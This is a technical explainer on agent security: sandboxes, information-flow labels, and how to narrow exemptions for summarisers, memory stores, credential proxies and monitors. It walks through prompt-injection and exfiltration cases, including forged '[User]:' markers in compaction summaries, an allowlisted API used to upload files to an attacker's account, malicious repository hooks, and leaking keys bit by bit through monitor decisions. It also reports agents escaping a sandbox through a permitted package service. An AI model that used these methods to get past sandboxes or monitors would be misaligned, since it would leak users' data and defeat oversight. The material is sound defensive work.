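The user had to answer an average of 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks when GAAP stored the answers, and 3.8 when it didn't. One early task needed 57 questions without stored answers and seven with them. The reduction may be smaller in ordinary use, because 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20.

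### In the operating system

A sandbox restricts a program and everything that program starts:

1. A tool, a script or a program started by a script tries to open a file or connect to an address.
2. The operating system, or a network proxy, compares the path or address with a list.
3. It allows the action, refuses it or passes the question to the user.

This closes the gap that `ping` used, if the sandbox also restricts address lookups. But the operating system has no record of which document the data came from. If an agent may read the payroll and connect to the mail server, the sandbox will let it mail the payroll to a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a browser, where the operating system can restrict the folders the browser writes to, but only the browser can control which cookies it sends to a website.

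A sandbox therefore can't replace flow labels, but it can make the agent use them. If the sandbox permits only the gateway's address, a script can't contact a mail server directly.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes two designs. One is Claude Code's sandbox, which lets programs read files and write inside the project folder but denies network access by default. Adding the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so an injected instruction or a careless approval can let a command run without restrictions.

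Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user selects and some settings. The agent loop originally ran there too, so no component had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic moved the loop outside because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because code the agent runs is still confined to the virtual machine.

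These limits matter even with flow labels, as an internal test at Anthropic showed. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a flow-control system would normally label them trusted, and a policy that permits any release from a trusted context would have allowed the transfer. Blocking access to the address or the credentials file would have stopped the leak.

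### Parts of the scaffold outside the sandbox

The scaffold itself runs code, including hooks, which are commands triggered by events such as the user submitting a prompt. Configuration files can contain the commands that start local tool servers, and packaged skills can include scripts. NVIDIA warns that hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox. If the agent can edit the files that define them, it can write a command inside its permitted folder that the scaffold later runs without restrictions. The scaffold has then endorsed the agent's output, even though no one decided that it should.

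Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file with a hook in a code repository. Claude Code read the file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran the hook. It now waits for the user's answer before reading or running a project's configuration.

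NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writes outside the agent's working folder.
- Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including in its working folder. The user has to edit them by hand and can't approve an edit by the agent.

It also recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including hooks and tool servers, and giving the sandbox its own kernel. Files outside the working folder should be unreadable by default, and the agent should not have access to secrets. Companies should set some prohibitions that individual users can't override. Any other action that breaks the isolation rules needs approval each time. GAAP, by contrast, stores approvals, but each one covers only a single data item and recipient.

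Putting everything in the sandbox can be impractical. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. The company treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to enable. Each enabled server can do things for the agent that the sandbox prevents the agent's own code from doing, so it needs the same scrutiny as an exempt component.

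### Services on the allowlist

A network allowlist is a list of addresses that a sandboxed program is allowed to contact. A service on the list is in effect an exempt component, because it may store data, pass data to other people or contact addresses that the agent can't.

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could contain an attacker's API key and instructions for Claude to upload the user's files with it. The proxy checked only the destination, so the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it lets the agent use everything the service offers. A new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so Cowork can still reach the API but can't use someone else's account.

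In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached the internet mainly through a package service they were permitted to use, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

### Checking that no path avoids the checkpoint

Developers can look for gaps before an agent goes into use:

1. List everything the agent can cause to happen, starting with its sources and sinks. Add shell commands, memory, links in its replies and files that other programs run.
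2. Write down which check covers each item. Anything without one needs a check or has to be removed.
3. For each permitted service, find out what it can contact, whether it accepts other accounts and whether different runs can exchange data through it. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly as well as directly, except through a controlled service that supplies cached pages.
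4. List the files that the scaffold loads or runs, including its policies and labels. Confirm that the agent can't change them.
5. Make the checks fail on purpose. Stop the gateway, send an oversized request and break a policy rule. The action should be blocked each time.
6. Try to get around the checks with harmless data. Contact a tool server directly, start one program from another and attempt to edit a hook.
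7. Repeat the tests whenever a tool, server or permitted address changes.

OpenAI is automating tests like these with its own models. It is also adding a second network barrier outside the sandbox, so that one faulty control isn't enough to allow an escape. Passing the tests doesn't prove that escape is impossible, because a permitted service may have an undiscovered flaw.

### What products had adopted by late 2026

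Operating-system controls have reached ordinary users before flow labels. Claude Code includes a sandbox, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as optional, citing documentation accessed in October 2026. By default, Cowork confines the code its agent runs. Anthropic's account of the two products covers files, network access and inspection of tool results, but doesn't describe labels that follow data through a task.

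Microsoft offers such labels only as an experiment. In June 2026, it documented FIDES as available only for Python agents, with a .NET version to follow. Developers have to turn on experimental mode in Copilot CLI and request labels from GitHub's server. SAMOS and GAAP are research prototypes.

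## Deciding whether a component should be exempt

Once developers put a check on every path, some component usually stops working, and the quickest fix is to exempt it from the check. Before doing that, they need to know which flow the check blocked and whether a different design would make that flow unnecessary. If not, they still have to decide how far they can trust the component.

### Naming the forbidden flow

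A usable description of a flow names the data, its label, where the component has to send it and the rule that forbids this. "The summariser needs access to everything" is too vague because it leaves out the destination and the rule. For the issue-sorting agent, the description might be that the agent opens a private configuration file to check a setting, then posts a public comment, and that the confidentiality policy forbids private data in public comments. The agent therefore needs permission to release one setting from one file, which is much narrower than permission to post private data in general.

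Williams recommends sorting exemptions by the kind of requirement they relax, such as the flow rules, owner-controlled permissions or auditing. A program without a given kind of exemption then can't interfere with that requirement. For flow labels, the most useful division is between confidentiality and integrity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents, with an endorsement command that can remove an untrusted mark but can't lower a confidentiality label. The command also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it. A component that has to act on an address from a web page could therefore have the address endorsed without gaining any right to release the payroll.

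Sometimes this step shows that no rule forbids the flow. FIDES, for example, lets an agent read confidential data and checks what the agent does afterwards. A component that reads everything may need no exemption if it sends its output only to people cleared to see everything it reads.

### Four alternatives to an exemption

The simplest alternative to an exemption is to give the component's output the higher label, as Microsoft's design does when Alex's agent summarises his mail. Alex can read the summary, so the summariser needs no special permission. This works whenever the people who need the output are allowed to read all of the inputs.

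If Marco needs a summary too, the developers can run one copy of the summariser per label. Marco's copy reads only messages that Marco may see, so it has no restricted content to leak to him. The copies must not share any state. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a set of machine-checked proofs about agents, requires a new session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, not only the visible context. If labels are sets of readers, the number of copies can become unmanageable, because ten people can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different groups. This alternative therefore suits systems in which only a few labels occur.

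A third option is to split off the small part that needs the flow. In the GitHub example, a short function could read the private file and return "on" or "off". The developers would exempt the function and keep the agent under the rules. They would have to hard-code which setting the function reads, because if the agent could ask about any line of any file, an attacker could have the agent extract the whole repository one answer at a time.

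*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar split for untrusted data. One model reads the data and may pass only restricted types, such as integers, to the model that chooses actions. Because the first model can't pass free text, an attacker can't use it to send written instructions to the second, but may still cause it to pass a wrong number.

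The last alternative is to reverse the direction of the request. Suppose an agent that has read a confidential merger plan searches the web for the other company. The query reveals the company's name, and whoever runs the search engine can choose the reply after reading it. Dongol leaves such tools out of the proofs for this reason. The agent can avoid sending the query if a process with no private data downloads a standard set of business pages every night and passes them to the agent, which searches the local copy. The confidentiality rules permit this, but the developers have to predict which pages the agent will need.

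### Five questions about the component

If none of the alternatives works, the developers should ask five questions about the component that needs the flow.

1. **Does untrusted data reach it?** File names, error messages and settings count as well as the main input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. Anything the model can call therefore has to withstand hostile input, as an operating-system kernel has to handle any request from a hostile program.

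2. **Does code fix its behaviour, or does a model produce it?** People can check code against a specification. Nobody can write an equally exact specification of what a language model will do with every input. Christodorescu and colleagues add that models represent text as continuous numbers, so attackers can use search and optimisation methods to find harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation.

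3. **How much can its output carry?** A choice among k answers carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight carries three. Repeated answers add up. If a component reveals whether a four-digit PIN is above a number the caller chooses, 14 answers are enough to find the PIN. Free text can carry the whole secret at once.

4. **Can people examine it in full?** *Kairos* (2026), a design that monitors everything leaving an agent's isolated environment, requires its trusted parts to be small enough to validate. The examination also has to cover whatever controls the component. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a compiler may read research code that a coding agent may not. Developers then have to trust the build files as well, because an agent that can edit a build recipe can make it print a protected file.

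5. **What is lost if it fails?** The developers should take the most sensitive data the component reads and the widest audience it can reach, and assume that the data gets there. They should also consider whether anyone could undo the damage. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make competitors forget a merger plan.

An exemption is reasonable if code determines the component's behaviour, people have examined the code and everything that controls it, and the company could tolerate the worst failure that remains possible. The examination has to be more thorough when the potential loss is greater.

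A model that reads untrusted text and writes free text for a wider audience should not be exempt, because no examination can rule out a leak of everything it has read. If the model can return only a few fixed answers, the decision depends on how useful those answers are to an attacker and how many the attacker can collect.

### Writing exempt programs into the policy

The Aqua Book, Williams's guide, divides exempt programs into those that conform to the system's overall policy and those that extend it. A terminal server takes input at several security levels, so it may need an exemption from some flow rules. It still conforms if it prevents leaks between its trusted connections and other channels. A program that downgrades documents extends the policy because it moves information in a direction the basic rules forbid. The written policy then needs another rule stating which documents the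 program may downgrade and when.

If a policy leaves out exempt programs, readers can't tell from it what the system permits, because the system allows whatever those programs actually do as well as what the policy allows ordinary programs to do. Williams says the gap between the policy and what the system permits tends to depend on how much the exempt programs interact with ordinary ones. An exempt summariser that writes into every agent's context would make much of the policy misleading, while an exempt backup program that no agent can call would matter less.

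The rule for an exempt program can be short. Williams says it is usually much weaker than a full statement of what the program should do. For example, the function that reads the configuration file must return only "on" or "off", but returning "on" by mistake is an ordinary bug and doesn't break the rule.

Written procedures have to cover misuse that is hard for software to detect. The documentation should show how the software and the procedures together stop an administrator from editing the audit trail to falsify evidence about other users. If a program is exempt from one rule, the system should still enforce all the others on it.

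### Five common components

The table gives typical answers to the five questions for components that developers often want to exempt.

| Component | Untrusted data? | Code or model? | Output | Full examination? | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| summariser | yes | model | free text | no | everything it read |
| shared memory store | yes | code, often with a model that compresses entries | free text | storage code only | entries from every user |
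| logger | yes | code | free text or fixed fields | yes | everything in the log |
| credential proxy | yes | code | a credential in a fixed place | yes | the keys and what they unlock |
| monitor | yes | often a model | reports, and allow or block | not if it is a model | missed attacks, or a small leak with each decision |

#### Summariser

A summariser should not be exempt. Giving the summary the higher label, or writing a separate one for each audience, usually solves the problem without an exemption, and there is good evidence that trusting summaries by default is unsafe.

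Coding agents summarise their own conversation when the context window fills up, then continue from the summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine agents. Five of them first turn the conversation into a single string, with plain-text markers such as "[User]:" to show who is speaking. An attacker can put the same marker in a web page so that the text after it looks like the user's. In these five agents, the forged text entered the summary as a user instruction 87–100% of the time. The other four keep the speaker's role in a separate field that the page can't alter, and the attack never worked on them.

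The five scaffolds in effect endorsed any text that contained the right marker. In live runs of one of them, pi, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time when the page contained the forged line, and never when it didn't.

Checking the summary afterwards isn't enough to justify an exemption. Dabirsiaghi compared statements attributed to the user with the user's real messages, which caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier rated nearly all summaries of toxic conversations as safe, but the summaries still made later replies more toxic.

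Developers can also remove tools that the summariser doesn't need. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up Alice's account number and then reads an email that tells it to open a web address containing the number. If the scaffold withdraws web access when the agent first reads untrusted text, the number can't leave this way. The agent can still show Alice a summary, since that doesn't require the web. Withdrawing access later leaves time for an attack, and an agent that has to answer the email must still be able to send messages.

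#### Shared memory store

A shared memory store has to accept data with any label and return it to agents that work at different labels. A separate store for each label avoids this, but then teams can't easily share what their agents have learned.

If agents need to share stored entries, developers can separate the code that stores the entries from the model that compresses them. The storage code can have a conforming exemption, but it must return every entry with its original label, and only to agents that are allowed to read it. The compressing model needs no exemption, since its output can take the combined label of its inputs. The scaffold should store that label outside the text that the model rewrites.

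*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) shows why the label can't be part of the text. The notes in the experiment said that an action was authorised but that nobody had verified this. Without an attacker, summarisers dropped the warning in 10–13% of outputs, and models that compress memories dropped it in 36–90%. When notes passed through a summariser and a compressor before reaching a monitor, the monitor approved 57–81% of risky actions, depending on the model, compared with 0–5% when the warning was intact. A better summariser preserved the wording far more often, but the monitor still approved 43–48% of risky actions. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data.

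Memory entries should keep the label of their original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested false information that reached memory through a trusted tool. The attack always succeeded when the entry inherited the tool's trust rating, and never when it kept its source's lower rating. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), filtering failed when it was applied to memories that an ordinary summariser had already processed, because the information about their sources was unreliable by then. The proposed defence therefore checks a memory's recorded authority before the agent acts on it, rather than relying on the memory's wording.

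The potential harm is large because memory persists after the session ends. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let a web page plant an instruction in the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the addresses of invisible images.

#### Logger

A log can carry the highest label of anything the logger records. Writing to it then discloses nothing to people with lower clearance, so the logger needs no confidentiality exemption.

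Integrity is harder, because investigators rely on the log even though much of its text comes from untrusted sources. The scaffold can split each record so that the fields it generates (the time, tool name, labels and decision) are trusted, while the call's arguments and results go into a separate field marked untrusted. Investigators can then rely on the record that a call took place without trusting the call's contents.

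The forbidden flow usually happens later, when a company sends its logs to an outside service or opens them to all its developers. A small program can export counts and error codes from a fixed list and leave out the text. People can examine the whole program, so a narrow exemption for it is reasonable. Even these fields reveal something, because a refusal in an exported log could tell an outsider how the monitor judged a secret.

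The logger shouldn't have permission to edit old records. Williams describes an arrangement in which a special account called "auditor" owns the audit trail, and only programs written for that purpose, if any, can change it.

#### Proxy that inserts credentials

An agent that calls a paid service needs the service to receive a key, but the agent doesn't need to know the key. With a proxy, the agent's request goes to the component that holds the key, rather than the key going to the agent, so the key stays out of the agent's reach. The proxy still has to send the key outside the company. A simple confidentiality rule forbids this, and raising a label can't make it permissible.

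Docker's *Manage credentials* describes such a proxy for the company's agent sandboxes. The proxy determines whether each outgoing request matches a declared service, which header to write and what value to put in it. The agent sees only a placeholder. The proxy forwards unencrypted HTTP requests without inserting the key.

This proxy is a good candidate for an exemption because its behaviour is fixed by code and it should send the key only to services meant to receive it. The examination has to cover the configuration that declares those services, because an agent that could edit it might add an attacker's address. It also has to cover replies, since a service that repeats request headers in its error messages could send the key back to the agent.

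The exemption should cover only the key. The agent writes the rest of the request, so the scaffold still has to check it, or a private file could leave with valid credentials attached. Docker says the proxy leaves agent-supplied credentials in ordinary HTTP requests, so another rule has to stop the agent from using an attacker's key in those requests. Turning on the optional `passthrough` setting gives up part of the isolation because it sends the real token response into the sandbox.

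#### Monitor that reads everything

A monitor needs no exemption to write down, even though it may read every message, file and tool call, if its reports keep the highest label and go only to people cleared for everything. All of its information then flows upward. This holds even if the monitor is a language model that attackers can fool.

The monitor can leak secrets when it blocks actions, because its decisions may depend on them and the agent, and sometimes an outsider, can learn whether it allowed a call. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and her approval covers one message. An injected instruction then makes the agent try to send a private value first.

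- If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks it, and the reply goes out at the planned time.
- If the value is the same as the approved text, the monitor lets it through. The reply thus arrives one step early, and the monitor blocks the planned copy because the approval has been used up.

The recipient gets the same single message in both cases, but anyone who times it learns whether the private value matches the reply. A series of n visible decisions to allow or block can reveal up to n bits. Twenty decisions could identify one value among about a million if the attacker can choose what the monitor tests.

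It is usually better for the scaffold to exempt only the monitor's decision than to give each refusal the monitor's own label. If refusals carried that label, one refusal would raise the agent's context to the highest label, and the agent could send almost nothing afterwards. The monitor should return only "allow" or "block", because a written explanation could carry any secret the monitor has read.

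The monitor also shouldn't be able to override the label checks. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do, much as an operating system controls programs. Its model classifiers can veto or escalate an action but can never permit one. A fooled monitor might then miss an attack or block useful work, but it couldn't allow a data flow that the labels forbid.

### When to exempt and when to redesign

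The best argument for exemptions is that rules don't protect anyone if nobody can work under them. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, uses the term "information flow deadlock" for cases where mismatched labels permanently block a transfer. Costa and colleagues point out that with a basic context label, a single untrusted or confidential result restricts which tools the agent can call afterwards. People whose agent is often blocked may turn the labels off if they can, which removes the check on every flow. Exempting a component so that it can return one private setting gives up far less protection than that.

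Turning off other protections is already easy. Of the nine coding agents Dabirsiaghi examined, pi has no permission prompts and the other eight have a mode that approves actions automatically. This doesn't show how often people use such modes, or that they would treat flow labels the same way, but it makes the concern plausible.

The argument for redesign is that every exemption adds code, settings and inputs that someone has to verify, as with the compiler's build files. Exemptions can also combine to allow a flow that nobody approved. If one component may turn private mail into summaries for all staff, and another may publish staff documents, together they can publish information from private mail. Ten exempt components have 90 ordered pairs to check, and longer chains are possible.

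SAFEFLOW handles deadlock by having a trusted verifier make the smallest label change that lets the data through. This keeps the label changes in one place, but the verifier is a "trusted reasoning component" with more authority than anything else in the system. If the verifier is a language model, it needs the kind of exemption that a summariser shouldn't get.

Developers should therefore try a redesign before granting an exemption, and run the agent's ordinary tasks to measure how much each alternative impairs them. A security proof doesn't measure this, because even a monitor that denies every call is secure under Dongol's definition. If the alternatives leave essential work undone and the remaining flow fits in a small piece of code with a narrow output, as with the credential proxy, an exemption is better than a system that people switch off.

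Some work fits neither case, such as when an analyst needs a model to turn a confidential report into a public one and the output has to be free text. The developers can keep the model's draft confidential and require a separate decision for each release, so the model never has standing permission to publish.

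## Making an exemption as narrow as possible

An exemption often permits much more than its purpose requires, as the print spooler's did. Sabelfeld and Sands classify limits on releases by four questions: what information a component may release, who controls the release, where in the system it may happen, and when. Developers can narrow an exemption by answering each question separately. For the short function that tells the issue-sorting agent whether a private setting is on, the answers might be:

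| Question | Broad exemption | Narrow exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What? | anything in the private repository | "on" or "off" for one setting |
| Who? | anyone who can influence the agent | the repository's owners, who choose the setting in advance |
| Where? | from any private file to any public channel | from one file to comments in one public repository |
| When? | at any time | once per issue, until the owners withdraw permission |

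Limiting how much data an exemption releases may achieve little unless the policy also limits which data. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, a shop may record at most four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase, but the policy doesn't fix which four. An attacker who can choose the digits gets a 16-digit number from four purchases. If the shop always records the last four, further purchases reveal nothing new.

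Endorsement can be limited in the same way, by restricting when it can happen and what it covers. For example, a system might trust an outside file only after checking its signature, and then only as a source of version numbers.

### Where: two labels for a partly trusted program

In Bell and LaPadula's model, a trusted subject could write to any level below its own. Later designs gave each program two labels, which Williams calls "view-max" and "alter-min". View-max is the highest level the program may read, and alter-min is the lowest level it may write. The program is exempt from the flow rules only to the extent that alter-min is below view-max.

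With the levels Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, the two labels determine how many downward flows the exemption opens:

| Highest level it may read | Lowest level it may write | Downward flows opened |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Unclassified | 6 |
| Secret | Unclassified | 3 |
| Secret | Confidential | 1 |
| Secret | Secret | 0 |

If the range from alter-min to view-max covers m levels, the exemption allows m(m − 1)/2 downward flows. A program that turns Secret reports into Confidential ones needs only the flow from Secret to Confidential. If its exemption is limited to that flow, an attacker who takes over the program still can't use it to read Top Secret files or write to Unclassified ones.

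Reader sets can also be used to narrow an exemption. Suppose a component may read data restricted to Alex and Priya, and may write data that Alex, Priya and Marco can read. A fault in the component could reveal the restricted data to Marco but not to the rest of the company.

GEMSOS, a secure operating system, gave every process two labels, each with a confidentiality part and an integrity part. A process could therefore be exempt from integrity rules but not confidentiality rules, or the reverse. For a component that endorses addresses from web pages, only the integrity parts would differ, and both confidentiality parts would be public.

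Giving the print spooler two labels wouldn't have helped much. It had to read Top Secret files and delete Unclassified ones, so its range would have covered all four levels and allowed all six flows. The labels limit which levels a program can connect, but not what it does at those levels.

Type enforcement can make an exemption more specific by using a table that lists which programs may use which types of data, and how. In LOCK, a secure system that Williams describes, the password file had its own type, and only the appropriate trusted programs could access it. Even the system's security officer couldn't change the types of such files. When developers added a trusted database to LOCK, table entries kept the new trusted programs from interfering with the old ones.

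Such a table can also force data through a series of programs in a fixed order, an arrangement known as an assured pipeline. For an agent that publishes reports, the table might have three rows:

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| agent | source documents | drafts |
| checker | drafts | checked reports |
| publisher | checked reports | public website |

The agent can't write checked reports, and the publisher can't read drafts, so every report has to pass through the checker. The checker needs permission only for this one step, not a general right to write to lower levels. But the table only ensures that the checker runs, so a checker that approves everything would still satisfy it.

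### Who: granting an exemption twice

The Army Secure Operating System (ASOS) had a set of named exemptions, including one from Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing data to a lower security level. According to Williams, a process could hold an exemption only if the developers granted it when they built the system and the parent process also granted it when starting the process. Most processes could therefore never have an exemption, and the others ran with theirs only when they needed it.

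Each requirement stops a different kind of misuse. If an attacker makes an exempt program start a command shell, the shell gets no exemption because the developers never listed it. If an ordinary program with no exemption to pass on starts a listed program, such as a document downgrader, the downgrader runs without its exemption. A scaffold could apply the same rule to the function that reads the private setting, so that the function is exempt when the scaffold calls it for an issue but not when a script written by the agent calls it.

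ASOS was much less strict about integrity. Any process could read data of lower integrity than its own, on the assumption that it would check the data itself when necessary. Microsoft made a similar choice in Windows Vista. This assumption suits language models poorly because they can't reliably tell data from instructions.

### Labels that record an owner

In older military systems, a central security officer controlled the release of data. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) instead lets the data's owners decide. Each label lists the owners and the readers each owner permits. A reader needs permission from every owner.

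Take the reply that Alex's agent writes after reading Priya's sales preview and Marco's message. With plain reader sets, its label is {Alex}, which doesn't record whose permission Marco lacks. With owners, the label is:

{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}

Alex is the only person on both lists. If Priya adds Marco to her list, the reply can go to Marco. Neither Marco nor a component acting for him can make that change, because each owner controls only their own part of the label. An exemption granted by Marco therefore can't release Priya's figures, even when the same text contains data from both of them.

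Myers and Liskov use a medical study to show how a narrow exemption limits trust. Patients authorise a small program, the data extractor, to remove their names and pass abridged records to the researchers. The researchers then run a statistics package from another supplier. The package is a reader of the records but not an owner, so it can analyse but not release them.

The result combines the researchers' data with the supplier's database, so both parties' restrictions apply to it. The supplier has to lift its restrictions on the result before the researchers can read it, and the researchers have to lift theirs before they can publish it. The supplier can lift its restrictions on a single result without giving up control of the database.

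Their other example is a bank that keeps a running total of its assets. The total depends on deposits, which are controlled by the customers who made them, and on the bank's private accounts. A small program called the totaller acts with the authority of both the customer and the bank, so it can add the amount of a deposit to the total. The rest of the bank's software can read the deposit but has no right to release it. Customers might trust the totaller more if it were a certified standard component or belonged to an auditor outside the bank's control.

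### Tags and rising labels in Flume

Flume, an extension to Linux, applies the same idea to whole processes. Krohn and Tromer explain in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that any process can create a tag t to mark private data. The right to add the tag to a process's label is t⁺, and the right to remove it is t⁻.

To protect a file, its owner gives everyone t⁺ and keeps t⁻. Any program can then add t to its own label and read the file. From then on, it can send messages only to processes that also have t, and it can't write to the network until someone with t⁻ authorises the release. A program that has read files with several tags needs separate permission for each tag.

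Flume also requires a process to request a change to its own label. In many other systems, including agents with a context label, the label rises automatically when new data arrives. Krohn and Tromer describe how two programs could use automatic changes to leak a secret. Suppose a program with private data wants to send the bits 01 to an unlabelled accomplice:

1. The accomplice starts two unlabelled helpers, one for each bit.
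2. The program sends a message to the first helper, because the first bit is 0. It sends nothing to the second.
3. The first helper's label rises, so it can no longer contact the accomplice.
4. After an agreed time, the second helper reports that it received nothing. The accomplice records a 1 for that bit and a 0 for the other.

The accomplice now has the secret but still has no label. With more helpers, this method could leak kilobits per second in Asbestos, an earlier operating system. The method fails in Flume because each helper has to decide whether to accept private data before any message arrives. If it accepts, it can't report to the accomplice, whether or not a message arrives. If it doesn't, it never receives the message.

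A scaffold that runs several agents could have the same leak if an agent's label rises whenever another agent contacts it. An attacker could exploit this leak without an exemption. Setting each agent's label before it starts, and not changing it afterward, would prevent this version of the attack.

Krohn and Tromer prove noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. The proof covers neither Flume's code nor leaks through hardware such as the processor and disk.

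### HiStar's administrator and virus scanner

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, presents an operating system without a superuser, the Unix administrator account that can read and change everything. HiStar's only fully trusted code is the kernel, about 15,200 lines of C and 150 lines of assembly. Any running program can create a category, HiStar's term for a tag, and then owns it. Only an owner can release data in that category or pass on the right to do so.

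An administrator still has to reclaim disk space from files they can't read. HiStar therefore separates deleting an object from reading it. Every object is in a container, and anyone who can write to the container can delete the objects in it without reading them. The administrator also sets the top-level limits on storage. Users can let the administrator log in as them, as in Unix, but the system doesn't require it.

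A virus scanner shows what this does for a component that has to read everything. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, had more than 40,000 lines of code and needed frequent updates. On Linux, a malicious version could leave private data in a temporary file for its own update program to send out. On HiStar, the user starts the scanner through a 110-line program called `wrap`:

1. `wrap` starts with the user's privileges and creates a new category.
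2. It creates a private folder for temporary files and starts the scanner with a label in that category.
3. The scanner and its helper programs can read the user's files. They can't change those files or send anything to the network or the update program.
4. `wrap` owns the category, so it can pass the scanner's result to the user's terminal.
5. It stops the scanner after a set time, which limits how much could leak through covert channels.

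Scanning a 100 MB file took 18.7 seconds with or without `wrap`. If `wrap` and the kernel work correctly, the labels keep the scanner from leaking the files it reads, though it can still miss a virus. `wrap` has all the user's privileges, so a bug in it could be serious, but it is short enough for someone to read in full.

Developers could treat an agent's model like the scanner. The model would read private data under a restrictive label, and a short program would have the right to release the model's answer. The scanner's result goes back to the owner of the files, but the model's answer may go to a wider audience, so the short program would also have to limit what the answer can contain.

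### What: how much an answer can carry

If each answer is a choice among k possibilities, n answers carry at most n log₂ k bits. The table shows how many releases it takes to carry a 128-bit encryption key:

| Permitted output | Most bits per release | Releases needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 | 128 |
| one of eight categories | 3 | 43 |
| a whole number from 0 to 999 | just under 10 | 13 |
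| 22 letters and digits, with capitals distinct | 131 | 1 |

Suppose an agent has read a private key and has an exemption that lets it assign each new issue to one of eight public categories. An attacker could open 43 issues, each containing an instruction to choose the category that encodes the next three bits of the key. Each category would look normal, but together they could reveal the whole key. FIDES's restricted answers limit how much each release reveals, but developers also have to limit how many answers an attacker can collect.

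Refusals and errors count as possible answers if outsiders can see them. A component that answers yes, no or "unavailable" can leak up to 1.58 bits per answer, so 81 answers could reveal a 128-bit key. Each answer may leak more if the attacker can also observe when it arrives.

HiStar's login system limits how much each password check can reveal and how many checks are allowed. If a user mistypes a name and sends a password to a malicious login service, that service can reveal only one bit about the password, which is whether it was accepted. A counter limits the guesses that can follow each logged login attempt. An agent's release counter should likewise be outside the agent's control. It should count releases for each secret across all sessions, so that an attacker can't reset it by starting a new session.

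The choice of question also affects how quickly the answers reveal a secret. Asking whether a four-digit PIN is above a chosen number finds it in at most 14 questions, while asking whether it equals a chosen number can take up to 9,999, even though each answer is a single bit in both cases. If the developers fix the question, repeating it reveals nothing new until the secret changes.

Leaking only a few bits can still do a lot of harm. Whether a merger will go ahead is a single bit, and it may be the only part of the plan that a competitor wants to know.

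HiStar also limits which events a program can reveal. Unix normally notifies a program when another program it started has finished, but even this notification can carry private information. HiStar's Unix library therefore offers specific releases for three events: a program's exit, a change to its storage limit and the creation of a file. The file creation release reveals the most because it includes the file's name. Developers can leave out any of these releases, and `wrap` gives the virus scanner none of the standard ones.

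An exemption that lets a program release an encrypted secret has to specify the encryption step as well as the information released. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss policies that allow this kind of release. If each encrypted value corresponds to exactly one secret, some formal definitions will also accept a program that releases the secret itself, because they compare only what the two outputs reveal in principle and ignore how hard it is to break the encryption.

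Releasing information can also reveal why it was released. Suppose a component may publish either of two confidential statements, and a secret vote determines which one. Anyone who recognises the published statement learns the result of the vote, even if the company meant to release only the statement. Under a definition by Mantel and Sands, the developers would have to declare that the program also releases the result of the vote, while a definition by Dam accepts the program without that declaration. Mantel and Sands's definition is safer for an exempt component because the developers must decide whether to reveal the vote.

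### Keeping attackers from influencing a release

Robust declassification, a condition introduced by Zdancewic and Myers, requires that an attacker can't manipulate a system into revealing more than they could learn by watching it. If two sets of secrets look the same to someone who only observes the system's public behaviour, they must also look the same to someone who can change the parts of the system that attackers control.

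If an agent publishes a department's average salary every Monday, the release is robust as long as outsiders can't affect the calculation. But if an email can make the agent leave out one employee, the sender can work out that person's salary.

Sabelfeld and Sands treat robustness as a question of who controls a release. It doesn't limit what the system releases, so publishing the whole payroll every Monday would be robust if attackers couldn't influence it. A weaker version, qualified robustness, lets developers endorse particular untrusted inputs. For example, a customer could choose which of his own invoices to receive, but not another customer's.

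Microsoft presents its sample rule for sending a message to a Teams channel as an example of robust declassification. The rule works as follows:

1. Deny the call unless a later line produces a different decision.
2. Read the integrity label of the context and the list of people who may read the message.
3. Get the channel's members from Teams, and make a list of those who may not read the message.
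4. If the context is trusted, allow the call.
5. Otherwise, if the list from line 3 is empty, allow the call.
6. Otherwise, ask the user, and show the IDs of the people who would gain access.
7. If none of these lines applies, deny the call.

The condition for line 6 is that the list has at least zero people, which is always true if the list exists. Line 7 therefore seems to matter only when something has gone wrong, such as a failed request for the channel's members. When that happens in an untrusted context, the rule correctly blocks the message.

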